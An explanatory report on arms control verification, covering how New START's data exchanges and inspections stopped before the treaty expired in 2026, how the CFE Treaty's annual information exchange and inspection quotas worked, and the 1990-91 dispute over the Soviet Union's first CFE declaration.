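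In June 2023 the State Department denied Russia's accusations that the United States had violated the treaty, calling them "baseless attempts to distract from Russia's own actions," as quoted on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* page.

The inspection rules partly support the American position. Up to five inspectors could look into a converted tube, compare it with the features the United States had shown at an earlier exhibition, and confirm that it "remains incapable" of launching a missile. On submarines converted to carry cruise missiles, inspectors also checked that nobody had reconverted the launchers. The negotiators evidently expected that an owner might be able to reverse a conversion and relied on repeated inspections to detect it. But because of that reliance, the Russian objection became harder to dismiss after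 inspections stopped in 2020.

The US Senate had anticipated a similar problem with Russia. When it approved the treaty in December 2010, it required an annual report on any Russian conversion or elimination procedure that remained ambiguous.

New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission was responsible for handling the dispute. It had to meet at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise. The commission settled other technical questions. Its first agreement, in February 2012, set procedures for demonstrating the equipment used to exchange missile flight-test data, and its sixth changed the rules for that exchange. It never reached an agreement that ended Russia's objection to the conversions. The two governments nevertheless extended the treaty for five years in February 2021 and kept exchanging data.

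### How the exchange stopped

Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The updates and notifications continued for almost three more years, but inspectors could no longer check them against the missiles.

In August 2022, six months after it invaded Ukraine, Russia told the United States that it was temporarily closing its facilities to inspectors. According to the Russian foreign ministry, as reported by the state news agency TASS (2026), Western sanctions had kept aircraft with Russian inspectors out of foreign airspace and caused problems with transit visas and payments, so only the Americans could have carried out inspections. Russia then called off a meeting of the consultative commission planned for November in Egypt, where the two sides might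 have discussed these problems.

On January 31, 2023, the State Department reported to Congress that it could not certify Russia's compliance. It still thought Russia had probably been under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*.

President Vladimir Putin announced on February 21 that Russia was suspending the treaty. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), he cited British and French nuclear weapons and Western efforts to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. Russia stopped sending notifications on February 28, the day it formally notified the United States of the suspension. It also failed to send the next update, effective March 1. Russian officials said they would still observe the treaty's numerical limits.

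The United States regarded the suspension as legally invalid and held that Russia still had to provide the data. It proposed an emergency meeting of the commission in March, but Russia refused. On March 30, the deadline for the update, the United States began withholding its own figures. On June 1 it stopped sending notifications of changes to its missiles and launchers. These were two of four countermeasures that the US State Department (2023) described as proportionate and reversible and offered to drop if Russia returned to compliance. Russia did not, and neither side had resumed the exchange when the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

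### What each side could still know

After March 2023, each side had its satellites and an increasingly outdated list of the other's weapons. The two governments agreed in June 2023 to keep notifying each other of missile launches and major exercises, according to TASS. A launch notification can help prevent one side from mistaking a test for an attack, but it does not replace a list of missiles by base.

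For the United States, the main problem was counting deployed warheads. When a submarine enters long-term maintenance and its crew unloads the missiles, the warheads on them stop counting as deployed. Satellites may detect the submarine in the yard but cannot show how many warheads its missiles carried. Under the treaty, Russia reported the change in the missiles' status and regularly declared the number of warheads at the base.

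The State Department's report on 2024 shows how much uncertainty this caused. The department had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits. However, Russia had been close to 1,550 warheads in its last update, and the department thought it "may have exceeded" the limit by a small number during parts of the year. The department also conceded that data and inspections would not have removed all doubt. Inspectors could check at most ten missiles a year, so a small excess would have been hard to find. But to hide one, Russia would have had to put a false figure in writing and risk inspectors picking a missile that revealed it.

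Russia had a similar problem with American submarines. Lewis expected some to return to port and go out again with more warheads, and he thought the Navy might also restore the disabled tubes. He said the Russians would not know in either case.

### Where talks stood in late 2026

In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include data exchanges or inspections. President Donald Trump called it a good idea but gave no official reply. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty," and his administration wanted China to be part of it. Russian officials said on February 11 that they would keep to the limits as long as the United States did.

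American and Russian negotiators also discussed the subject in Abu Dhabi that week, during talks on Ukraine. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said both sides saw a need to start arms control talks quickly. Asked about an Axios report that they had considered an informal deal to keep the limits for at least six months, he said an informal extension was hard to imagine.

Later in February, American officials met a Russian delegation in Geneva and planned to meet a Chinese one the next day, an unnamed US official said in Cumhuriyet's *Dünyanın gözü Cenevre’de* (2026). These contacts do not seem to have led to regular talks. Six months after the expiry, a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026) that Russia and the United States had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

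The leaders of the United States, Russia and China then met in Shenzhen on November 19, in their first three-way summit. In a statement released by the White House, they said that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. They announced no concrete arms control agreement, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. President Xi Jinping also proposed a way for the three governments to communicate in a crisis. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, and China has long insisted that they make large cuts before it accepts limits.

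The promise of dialogue was new for China, which had refused three-way arms control negotiations. But even a favorable opinion piece, Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START*, acknowledged that the leaders had not set a date for the dialogue or committed to cutting their arsenals. In late November 2026, the United States and Russia still had no agreement to resume data exchanges or inspections.

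## The annual information exchange under the CFE Treaty

Twenty-two NATO and Warsaw Pact countries signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) on November 19, 1990. The breakup of the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia later raised the number of parties to 30. The parties had to account for more than 100,000 tanks, guns and aircraft at more than 3,000 units and sites, and each party sent its declaration to all the others. START's inspectors dealt with only a few thousand missiles and bombers, many of which they could follow individually.

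The treaty limited equipment rather than troops. Earlier talks on reducing troops in Central Europe ran from 1973 to 1989 without an agreement. According to the US Senate report *Inspections and Verification*, the major obstacle was a dispute about how many troops the Warsaw Pact had there. The switch to equipment helped. Watson (2020) credits the treaty with more than 5,000 on-site inspections and the destruction of more than 70,000 weapons.

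### Five categories, from the Atlantic to the Urals

The treaty capped five categories of equipment. OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), a later revision that never took effect, repeats the original totals: 40,000 battle tanks, 40,000 artillery pieces, 60,000 armored combat vehicles, 4,000 attack helicopters and 13,600 combat aircraft. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each hold up to half of each total.

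These totals applied to the parties' land in Europe from the Atlantic Ocean to the Ural Mountains, including islands such as the Azores and Svalbard. The area excluded part of Turkey and all Soviet territory east of the Urals. The United States and Canada had no territory inside it, so they declared only the forces they stationed in Europe.

Each party also had to declare some equipment outside the treaty's limits because it resembled equipment the treaty limited. This included "look-alikes", which were vehicles similar to an armored personnel carrier or infantry fighting vehicle but unable to carry an infantry squad. Inspectors could ask the host to open a vehicle's doors and hatches to check this from outside. Without these declarations, an inspector who saw what looked like 40 personnel carriers at a base that had declared 30 could not have told whether the extra ten broke the rules.

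### The six charts

The treaty's *Annex on the Format for the Exchange of Information* sets out six charts for every party to fill in. A cover page gave the date of the exchange and the effective date of the figures.

Chart I lists the units of the army and air force, from the highest command down to brigades, regiments and independent battalions. Each line has a record number, the unit's name and the two commands immediately above it. Chart II has the national totals for each type of equipment. For tanks, armored vehicles and artillery, it also shows the totals in each of the treaty's geographic zones and the number in designated permanent storage sites, which were fenced depots whose contents did not count toward the limits on active units.

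Chart III linked the directory to the equipment. It listed each unit or installation that held equipment covered by the exchange, with its peacetime location and holdings. The coordinates were accurate to ten seconds, or about 300 meters. That was less precise than the INF Treaty's one second but more precise than the one minute that START usually required.

Chart IV covers equipment that did not belong to the regular armed forces or had left service. The *Protocol on Notification and Exchange of Information* required different levels of detail depending on why the equipment was in this chart. A party gave the location of each tank held by its internal security forces, but only regional totals for their armored personnel carriers. It gave national totals for equipment used solely in research. It had to identify a site with equipment awaiting export if the site normally held more than 15 tanks,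 armored vehicles and guns, more than five combat aircraft or more than ten attack helicopters.

Chart V lists the places open to inspection. A declared site was a base or other bounded location with at least one object of verification. An object of verification was a unit or facility that held treaty-limited equipment and counted toward the number of inspections a state had to accept. The chart gives the total equipment at each site and the amount belonging to each object of verification. Equipment that belonged to no object of verification had to be labeled "security," "decommissioned," "export," "reduced" (for vehicles awaiting conversion to civilian use) or "research." Chart VI lists the airports, seaports and border crossings where inspectors could enter the country.

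### One battalion's tanks

Suppose a country has 400 T-72 tanks, and its 2nd Tank Battalion has 31 of them. The battalion belongs to the 14th Brigade but has its own barracks 20 kilometers from brigade headquarters. Four retired T-55 tanks are parked at the same barracks awaiting disposal. The country's charts would include the following entries.

| Chart | Entry |
|---|---|
| I | 14th Brigade, record number 214, under the 5th Division and the 1st Corps |
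| II | 400 T-72s in the whole country, 60 of them in permanent storage sites |
| III | 2nd Tank Battalion, record number 216, with its coordinates and 31 T-72s; the total of 173 tanks for the 5th Division includes them |
| IV | Four T-55s awaiting disposal, at the same coordinates |
| V | Declared site 37, with 35 tanks: 31 belonging to object of verification 52 and four labeled "decommissioned" |
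| VI | The airport assigned to site 37 |

Chart I does not list the battalion because it covers units below the brigade level only if they are independent battalions. Chart III lists the battalion separately because it is more than 15 kilometers from its headquarters. If it were closer, the country could treat it as part of the brigade's location.

Suppose the country wants to hide ten of the battalion's tanks and changes 31 to 21 in Chart III. The units under the 5th Division no longer add up to 173, so the country also has to change that total, the corps total, the national total in Chart II and the figures for site 37 in Chart V. If it forgets one of them, any other party can find the mistake by adding up the figures. If it changes them all, the totals will agree, but an inspector at site 37 can still count 31 T-72s where the chart lists 21.

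Record numbers extend these checks from one year to the next. Unit 216 and site 37 keep their numbers in every later exchange, so a party cannot hide a battalion by renaming it. The country also numbers its objects of verification in sequence, and the last number must equal the total number of objects.

But the record numbers identify units and sites, whereas START's unique identifiers were assigned to individual missiles. If the battalion lent ten tanks to another base before an inspection there, inspectors who visited the two bases in different weeks could unknowingly count the same tanks twice. Inspectors could record serial numbers only in special cases, such as when they watched a party destroy equipment.

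The negotiators had considered stricter methods. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, lists sophisticated tags, permanent observation posts and production monitoring among the measures they left out. The United States at first wanted monitors at factory gates, as under the INF Treaty. According to Lowenthal's *The CFE Treaty* (1992), US allies feared that monitors would learn industrial secrets and put the allies' arms exports at a disadvantage. Instead, the parties had to report new equipment awaiting export and explain any large increase over two successive exchanges.

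Lowenthal thought no system could keep an exact tally of so much equipment. The looser system was defensible if the aim was to detect a buildup large enough to matter in a war. SIPRI reported that Western experts put that threshold at 20 to 30 percent above the limits. Counting a few tanks twice would not hide an excess that large.

### The timetable and changes between exchanges

The parties handed over their first declarations on the day they signed the treaty and had 90 days to correct them. A corrected figure counted as if the party had supplied it at signature. The parties exchanged data again 30 days after the treaty entered into force in 1992, and once more at the end of the 40 months they had to reduce their forces to the treaty's limits.

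In the regular exchange, held every year on December 15, CFE parties declared the holdings they would have on the following January 1, so that the figures were current at the start of the year in which inspectors would use them. Under the INF Treaty and START, parties instead declared what they had possessed on a past date.

Because full updates came only once a year, the rules for reporting changes in between were important. A party had to announce a permanent change in the structure of its forces at least 42 days ahead. If a unit's holdings in any category changed by 10 percent or more since the last annual exchange, the party had five days to report the new number. The battalion with 31 tanks could lose three (9.7 percent) without a report, but losing four (12.9 percent) would require one. The country could not avoid that report by removing the four tanks two at a time, because the comparison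 was always with the last annual figure.

Larger units could have larger unreported changes. A brigade with 93 tanks, for example, could gain or lose nine without notifying anyone. An honest declaration could therefore be several tanks off at many bases at any given time, and a small difference found during an inspection did not necessarily mean the declaration was dishonest.

Each December the parties also reported how much equipment had entered or left service in the previous 12 months, and how much had entered or left the treaty's area. Another party could use these figures to check the national totals:

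new total = old total + entered service − left service + entered the area − left the area.

If the invented country starts with 400 tanks, puts 20 new ones into service, retires 12 and sends 8 beyond the Urals, its next total should again be 400. The check is approximate because equipment that left the area and returned within seven days did not have to appear in these reports. For equipment that left and stayed away, the party also had to give its last reported location.

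A party that withdrew all the listed equipment from a declared site still had to report the location for three years if its armed forces continued to use the site. Other states then knew where to look if they suspected that the equipment had returned.

### How the declaration set the number of inspections

CFE tied the number of inspections a state had to accept to the number of objects of verification it declared, whereas INF and START gave each side a fixed number. Under the *Protocol on Inspection*, an object of verification was usually a brigade, a regiment, or an independent or separately located battalion that held treaty-limited equipment. Storage sites, independent repair units, military training establishments and military airfields also counted if they routinely held such equipment.

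According to SIPRI's study, the Soviet Union declared 910 objects of verification in February 1991, Germany declared 470, and the United States declared 169. The percentages below are from the protocol. The last column applies them to the Soviet figure as an illustration, since the Soviet Union broke up before the treaty entered into force.

| Period | Inspections a state had to accept, as a share of its objects of verification | With 910 objects |
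|---|---|---|
| First 120 days | 20 percent | 182 |
| Each of the next three years | 10 percent | 91 |
| The following 120 days | 20 percent | 182 |
| Each year after that | 15 percent | about 137 |

The percentage was highest at the beginning, when inspectors were checking the first figures, and after the reductions, when they were checking whether each state had reached its limits. It was lower in the three years between because inspectors could also watch the destruction of equipment, and those visits had no quota. Every state had to accept at least one inspection a year of its objects of verification, however few it had.

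Part of the quota could go to challenge inspections, in which inspectors could name any area of up to 65 square kilometers that was not on the list. These could make up 15 percent of a state's quota at first and 23 percent in the final period, or about 31 of the 137 in the Soviet example. They only partly addressed the problem of the undeclared warehouse. The state could refuse an inspection if it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no treaty-limited equipment. Each challenge inspection also counted against the quota for declared sites, so a country that looked for hidden tanks had fewer visits left to check the declared ones.

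The two alliances had argued over how to calculate the inspection quota. NATO wanted it to depend on a country's area and the amount of equipment there. The Warsaw Pact wanted it to depend on the number of units, storage sites and training camps. NATO officials objected that this would distort the results, because some countries had many sites with small arsenals and others had a few sites with large ones. But independent estimates cited by SIPRI suggested that NATO's formula would have led to 800 inspections a year at Warsaw Pact facilities and only 350 at NATO's.

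The final formula for the number of inspections was closer to the Warsaw Pact's. In February 1991, NATO countries had 1,899 objects of verification and the former Warsaw Pact countries had 1,507. At 15 percent, NATO would have had to accept about 285 inspections a year and the former Warsaw Pact countries about 226.

This arrangement rewarded a state for declaring fewer objects. Suppose a brigade has three battalions, each in its own barracks within 15 kilometers of headquarters. The state can declare the brigade and its battalions as four objects or as one. A state with 100 such brigades would have an annual quota of 60 inspections if it declared 400 objects, but only 15 if it declared 100.

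A state could legally merge a brigade's battalions into one object, and the protocol limited the harm. A team that chose the brigade could inspect all its territory, including the separate barracks. If 15 percent of objects were chosen at random, each battalion therefore had a 15 percent chance of a visit whether or not the state had merged it. But a team inspecting a merged brigade had more ground to cover with the same nine inspectors and 48-hour limit.

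Omitting an object altogether was worse, because inspectors could no longer choose it for a visit that the state had no right to refuse. A state with 910 objects that left out ten would also have to accept one or two fewer inspections a year, but that alone would hardly be worth the risk. Lowenthal reports that in December 1991 President George H. W. Bush told Congress that the Soviet Union's failure to report all its objects of verification was a violation, separate from its underreporting of equipment.

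Although their equipment counted toward the treaty's limits, some units were not objects of verification. The American *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection* gives the example of naval infantry units with tanks. Other states could inspect such units only through a challenge inspection, so a government had a reason to put tanks in them even though doing so did not lower its declared total.

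A group of friendly states could also use up one another's quotas. Each state could inspect any other member of its own group up to five times a year, and those inspections counted toward the inspected state's quota. SIPRI calculated that the six former Warsaw Pact countries could in principle make 150 such inspections a year, which was almost the group's entire 10 percent quota during the reduction years. The treaty did not allow states to inspect their allies just to keep others out, but that purpose would have been hard to prove. No single state could use more than half of another's annual quota.

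### A declared-site inspection

Suppose another country decides to inspect the 2nd Tank Battalion. It gives at least 36 hours' notice of the team's arrival and provides the inspectors' names and the airport, but does not name the site. The host can use the airport to narrow down the possible sites, because Chart V shows which sites each airport serves. Between one and 16 hours after landing, the team leader names site 37. From then, the host has up to six hours to prepare and must normally get the team there within nine.

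At the site, the escorts give the inspection team a diagram showing the boundary, major buildings, roads, entrances, and the area belonging to each object of verification. The team has half an hour to choose which object to inspect. A U.S. Department of Defense script for American bases in Europe instructed everyone involved to note when the commander presented the diagram, because the half hour began then.

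Before the inspectors start counting, the host's escorts give a briefing of no more than an hour, in which they must explain any difference between the latest declared figures and what is at the site. If six of the 31 tanks are away at a firing range, the escorts must name the range. If there are six too many, the escorts must say where the extra tanks came from, when they left and arrived, and how long they will stay.

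If more than 15 percent of the declared equipment was missing, the team could go straight to the place where the host said it was. Six missing tanks out of 31 is 19 percent, so the inspectors could go on to the firing range. Four missing tanks would be 13 percent, too few for the rule to apply. If the number of extra tanks exceeded the same threshold, the team could visit the declared site from which they had supposedly come. Such a visit counted as another inspection.

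During the count, inspectors could use binoculars, cameras, tape measures and laptop computers. At sites of 20 square kilometers or more, they could also ask for up to an hour in a helicopter. Inspectors could enter any place where the listed equipment was routinely present, but escorts could refuse access to a building whose only entrances were personnel doors no more than two meters wide, since a tank could not fit through them. Escorts could cover sensitive equipment or close off a "sensitive point," but then had to declare whether it contained listed equipment and take steps to show that it contained no more than they had declared.

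Suppose the escorts say 25 tanks are present, but the inspectors find only 24. The escorts have to respond promptly, perhaps by pointing to a tank under repair in a workshop. If the answer does not settle the matter, the inspectors can photograph the problem with an instant camera, so both sides can see the picture before they part. The inspectors then include the question, the host's explanation and any relevant photographs in their report.

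The inspection report followed a standard form, which gave the site, the times of arrival and departure, and how many pieces of each type of equipment the inspectors saw. The escorts could add comments and had an hour to countersign. The head of the escort team signed only to acknowledge receipt, which did not imply agreement with the count. Each side kept a copy, and the report generally also became available to the treaty's Joint Consultative Group.

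That group could discuss the missing tank but could not impose a finding. It decided by consensus, which the treaty defined as "the absence of any objection," so the inspected state, as a member, could block any decision. In practice, the discrepancy was documented, and other governments could raise it again or investigate it with another inspection.

### Azerbaijan's excess and Russia's missing figures

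The exchange could reveal a violation without an inspection. In December 2008, Azerbaijan declared 161 more tanks and 119 more pieces of artillery than the treaty allowed it, according to an American diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2008). A year earlier, it had declared excesses of 99 tanks and 64 artillery pieces. The figures were useful because Azerbaijan had supplied them itself and could hardly dismiss them as a foreign intelligence estimate. But declaring the excess did not make Azerbaijan reduce it, and the excess grew by more than half in both categories in one year.

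Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in December 2007, after a long dispute with NATO governments over ratifying the 1999 revision and withdrawing Russian troops from Georgia and Moldova. It stopped supplying CFE data from that month's exchange onward. At the December 2008 exchange, American diplomats had paper declarations from 27 of the 30 parties. Of the other three, Iceland had not yet sent its statement that it had nothing to declare; Belarus had sent its data only electronically, citing technical problems; and Russia was refusing to take part.

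The NATO parties, Georgia, Moldova and Ukraine nevertheless gave Russia their own data that year. They could hope this would make it easier for Russia to return, but it also let Russia know where their tanks were without disclosing where its own were. In November 2011 the United States announced that it would stop sending Russia its data and accepting Russian inspections, and other NATO parties did the same. These countries still exchanged data with the other parties, so Russia was now outside what the treaty had set up as a single exchange among all parties.

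Russia formally withdrew from the treaty on November 7, 2023, and the NATO parties responded by suspending their own participation. In March 2025, Simonet (2025) called the treaty "defunct" but suggested that its definitions and procedures could one day help design a ceasefire in Ukraine.

The Vienna Document, a set of political commitments among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, provides for a separate exchange. It sets no limits on equipment, and it includes countries that never joined CFE. As of November 2026, it still calls for each country to report its force structure, personnel and major weapons every year, effective January 1.

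While both exchanges were running, the Vienna Document partly made up for the missing Russian data. In December 2008 Russia withheld its CFE figures but submitted its Vienna Document ones, which the American cable describes as "significantly less detailed." Russia also left out an armored vehicle called the BRM-1K, which every other country that owned it reported as an infantry fighting vehicle. Russia appears to have stopped submitting even these figures after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If so, the annual exchange in 2026 covers most of Europe's armies but not Russia's, which is the one that most concerns its neighbors.

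## The dispute over Soviet CFE data, 1990 and 1991

The most serious dispute over CFE data concerned the Soviet Union's first declaration. On November 18, 1990, the day before the treaty was signed in Paris, officials from the 22 countries laid out their declarations on tables in Vienna's Hofburg Palace, then went from table to table collecting copies. The US negotiator Lynn Hansen said the exchange had the "aura of a bazaar," according to an official American history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists.

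The Soviet data listed 20,694 tanks, 13,828 artillery pieces, 29,348 armored combat vehicles, 6,445 combat aircraft and 1,330 attack helicopters. Western governments soon complained that these totals were far below their own estimates and that the Soviet Union had moved huge quantities of equipment out of the treaty's area before signing. They also objected that it had not counted equipment in several forces it considered exempt, and that it had listed far fewer objects of verification than other governments expected, so it would have to accept fewer inspections.

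These complaints were hard to separate at first because a tank missing from the list might have been in Siberia, in a naval unit, or hidden, or it might have existed only in a Western estimate.

### The gap of 20,000 to 40,000 items

A state had to destroy or convert the equipment it held above its limits, so a low declaration could reduce the number of weapons it had to destroy. When the leaders signed the treaty, the Los Angeles Times' *22 Nations Sign Pact to Slash Europe Arsenals* (1990) printed an estimate that the Soviet Union would have to give up 11,748 tanks to reach its limit of 13,150. Based on the figure it declared, it would have to give up only 7,544.

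American officials told President George H. W. Bush that the declaration was 20,000 to 40,000 items too low, including 6,000 to 11,000 tanks and 3,000 combat aircraft. The best evidence for the Soviet account was a letter that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze had sent to Secretary of State James Baker on October 13. According to the official history, the letter gave the following figures for the treaty's area. The totals below correct an addition error in the history's table.

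| | July 1, 1988 | August 1, 1990 | November 18, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 41,580 | 24,898 | 20,694 |
| Artillery | 42,400 | 18,300 | 13,828 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 57,800 | 32,320 | 29,348 |
| Total | 141,780 | 75,518 | 63,870 |

The last column matches the Vienna declaration exactly, so Baker and General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had received the disputed figures about three weeks before the exchange, along with a record of how Soviet holdings had fallen since 1988. This made it hard to argue that Soviet officials had invented the numbers at the last moment.

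But both documents came from the Soviet government, so the match between them showed only that its account was consistent. The dates are also odd, because a letter written on October 13 could only have forecast the holdings for November 18. Ten days before the letter, Shevardnadze had told reporters to expect about 76,000 items of ground equipment in the area at the end of the year, according to a Senate committee report hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. That figure was close to the August total and about 12,000 more than the Soviet Union declared.

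American officials later concluded that the declaration was a forecast. Richard Kerr, the acting director of central intelligence, told the Senate in July 1991 that it reflected what the Soviet Union intended to have in the area by the time the treaty entered into force, if not before. He also said that some weapons being moved east had arrived about a month after the signing. The declaration was therefore inaccurate on its effective date, even if later rail shipments made it accurate.

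The early Western estimates were much further off. In January 1991, US intelligence reduced the gap to about 2,000 to 3,000 items. Counting had been difficult because most Soviet equipment in the treaty's area was under cover, while the depots east of the Urals were mostly in the open. An analyst who assumed a tank was still in its shed until it appeared at a Siberian depot would have overestimated Soviet holdings in the area while equipment was moving east.

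Some of the gap remained in July 1991, when James Woolsey, the chief US negotiator, told the Senate about roughly 800 undeclared aircraft and 800 undeclared pieces of ground equipment. About 3,000 more items had reached the east so late that they were probably still in the treaty area when the treaty was signed. These total about 4,600 items, or 6 percent of what the Soviet Union had declared. The Soviets had already added 100 to 200 aircraft to their list, but said the other aircraft were old and did not meet the treaty's definition.

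In additional views printed with the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's report, one senator put the undeclared total at 18,000 items and called it fraud. The senator wanted to add them to the 19,670 that the Soviet Union had to eliminate under its own declared figures, which would have nearly doubled the requirement. The committee thought nobody would ever be able to confirm the 18,000, but it required the United States to keep seeking clarification, and to seek further reductions if the president determined that any party had held more than it declared.

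Most of the original gap therefore probably came from errors in Western estimates. The Soviet declaration was also wrong, but by thousands of items rather than tens of thousands.

### The equipment east of the Urals

In November 1990, Soviet diplomats said their army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and sent another 8,000 to Asian divisions or to depots beyond the Urals. Soviet holdings had fallen by 20,886 tanks since 1988, and this explained only about 12,000 of them.

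The Soviet government gave a fuller account seven months later in its *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). It said that between January 1989 and the signing, the Soviet Union had moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armored combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals. Units in the east received 20,800 of these 57,300 items, and the rest were stored or used for replacements and repairs. Together with the 4,000 tanks already explained, the new figures accounted for nearly all the missing tanks.

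The move was lawful because no state had yet signed the treaty, and the treaty's limits did not apply east of the Urals. Critics objected that the Soviet Union had avoided destroying weapons that the treaty was meant to eliminate. *Moscow's Actions Jeopardize Conventional Arms Control* (Jay Kosminsky, Heritage Foundation, 1990) said that NATO had expected it to destroy about 80,000 major items, and urged Bush not to sign without a binding promise to destroy the equipment that had gone east.

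Soviet diplomats cited the high cost of destroying equipment and the need to defend the border with China. Kosminsky replied that the Soviet Union could afford to build 3,400 tanks a year and already had 11,500 tanks facing China's 7,500. The Soviet side's better argument was that it lacked space west of the Urals to store the equipment withdrawn from Eastern Europe. President Mikhail Gorbachev had announced unilateral cuts in December 1988, to wide praise, and the new East European governments then wanted Soviet troops to leave.

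This explains why the Soviets moved so much equipment, but not why they moved so much of it just before the signing. Kerr compared the movement to the "Oklahoma land rush." Western governments could not allege a treaty violation, so they asked for assurances about the equipment's future.

### The equipment that the Soviet Union claimed was exempt

The Soviet Union had also transferred three army divisions to its naval infantry and to a new naval branch called the coastal defense forces. It said the treaty covered neither their equipment nor the armored vehicles of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operated its land-based nuclear missiles. The Senate committee's report lists the items in dispute after the Soviet Union corrected its data in February 1991.

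| | Coastal defense | Naval infantry | Strategic Rocket Forces | Civil defense | All four forces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 813 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 933 |
| Artillery | 846 | 234 | 0 | 0 | 1,080 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 972 | 753 | 1,701 | 18 | 3,462 |
| Total | 2,631 | 1,107 | 1,701 | 18 | 5,457 |

Other accounts give different totals. The official history's chapter on later destruction gives 6,289 items for the same four forces, which is probably the figure at signature. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the Soviet Union at first failed to count more than 6,000 items, including some held by internal security forces and by DOSAAF, a paramilitary training society. In February it agreed to count DOSAAF's equipment and the internal security forces' tanks and artillery, which left almost 5,500 items in dispute. Another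 figure, 3,738, covers only coastal defense and naval infantry.

The Soviet argument had some merit. The treaty left out naval forces at the United States' insistence, and Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defense minister, said that the equipment might belong in a future naval treaty. The negotiators had already agreed that naval infantry units did not have to be objects of verification, which suggested that these units had a special status. Article III of the treaty exempted armored personnel carriers used for internal security, and the Soviet Union said that the rocket forces used theirs for this purpose.

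The Western reply also relied on Article III, which counted all equipment of the five listed types in the treaty's area unless a specific exception applied, and had no exception for tanks or guns in naval units. When the negotiators wanted to treat naval equipment separately, as with land-based naval aircraft, they wrote a separate declaration. The rule exempting naval infantry units from routine inspections also fits the Western reading better, because there would have been little reason for it if the treaty did not cover those units' equipment.

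The Western reading was stronger, because the Soviet reading would have let any government evade a limit by transferring a division to its navy. The other 21 signatories all accepted the Western reading, including the Soviet Union's nominal allies. Baker told Foreign Minister Alexander Bessmertnykh, Shevardnadze's successor, that 22 countries had signed and "only one has changed the rules."

Inspectors could not have settled this dispute by counting, because by February both sides accepted that the coastal defense forces had 813 tanks and disagreed about whether the treaty's limits applied to them. The 18 civil defense vehicles were a partial exception, since Soviet officials never explained why they had left them out of the data.

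### The fall in objects of verification

In early October 1990, the Soviet negotiator Oleg Grinevsky told other diplomats to expect 1,600 Soviet objects of verification at signature and about 1,500 after the reductions. American officials expected more than 1,900. The Soviet Union declared fewer than 1,000, and its February 1991 figure was 910. The number of inspections due in the first 120 days was 20 percent of the number of objects of verification, so the drop from the expected 1,500 to 910 cut inspections from 300 to 182.

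Soviet diplomats explained that many support units had given up all their treaty-limited equipment in the move east and therefore no longer qualified for the list. Where this was true, the drop was a lawful result of the move. The naval units, however, still had tanks, and their absence from the list was part of the dispute over definitions.

The lower quota did not make the remaining declarations much harder to check. If six objects have false figures, inspectors who choose 300 of 1,500 objects at random have about a 74 percent chance of visiting at least one of the six. The chance is about the same if they choose 182 of 910. The greater risk was that a unit no longer on the list had secretly kept its tanks.

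### Seven months of pressure

The parties had until February 15, 1991, to correct their first declarations. The United States, Britain, Germany and Canada questioned the Soviet figures in the Joint Consultative Group, which met almost every month. Woolsey flew to Moscow in December, but Yazov refused to change his position on the exempt units. Woolsey told him that the United States would never accept it.

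On February 14 the Soviet Union submitted its corrections. The official history says that the new data retained "every essential element under dispute." That is accurate for the naval, rocket and civil defense forces, but not for DOSAAF and internal security, on which the Soviet Union made concessions. The same day, Baker said that Bush would not submit the treaty to the Senate. The other signatories also planned to delay ratification, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Tally of Weapons in Europe Questioned; Pact May Be in Danger*.

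Pentagon officials quoted in that article called the Soviet move "plain old chiseling." Others in the US government thought the Soviet military wanted to bring navies into the next round of talks and to keep what weapons it could in Europe after losing the Warsaw Pact as a buffer.

The dispute mattered to Moscow because it was also holding up START and a summit with Bush. Soviet officials offered not to repeat the maneuver if the three divisions could stay in the navy. In March they offered to count half of the roughly 5,000 disputed items, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Offer U.S. ‘Half a Loaf’ on European Arms Treaty*. The United States rejected both offers because either would have left the Soviet interpretation partly in place.

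Bush and Baker kept pressing Gorbachev's government in the spring. In late May, Gorbachev sent the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, to Washington with new proposals, and Baker and Bessmertnykh completed the agreement on June 1. Germany, Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia complained that the two powers were settling a 22-country treaty between themselves.

### The statements of June 14, 1991

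The signatories held an extraordinary conference in Vienna on June 14. In the *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), Moscow accepted legally binding obligations "outside the framework of the Treaty." The other 21 countries accepted these obligations as a basis for ratification in matching statements.

The naval units could keep their equipment, but the Soviet Union had to keep its total holdings, including theirs, within its overall limits. If they kept all 933 tanks, for example, other Soviet forces in the treaty's area could have no more than 12,217. The Soviet Union also agreed to reduce its equipment by a further 3,738 items, the number that the naval units had held at signature. It would destroy or convert 2,985 of these, or equivalent items beyond the Urals, and modify 753 armored personnel carriers into look-alikes that the treaty did not limit.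 The modification essentially meant replacing the seats on one side with ammunition racks.

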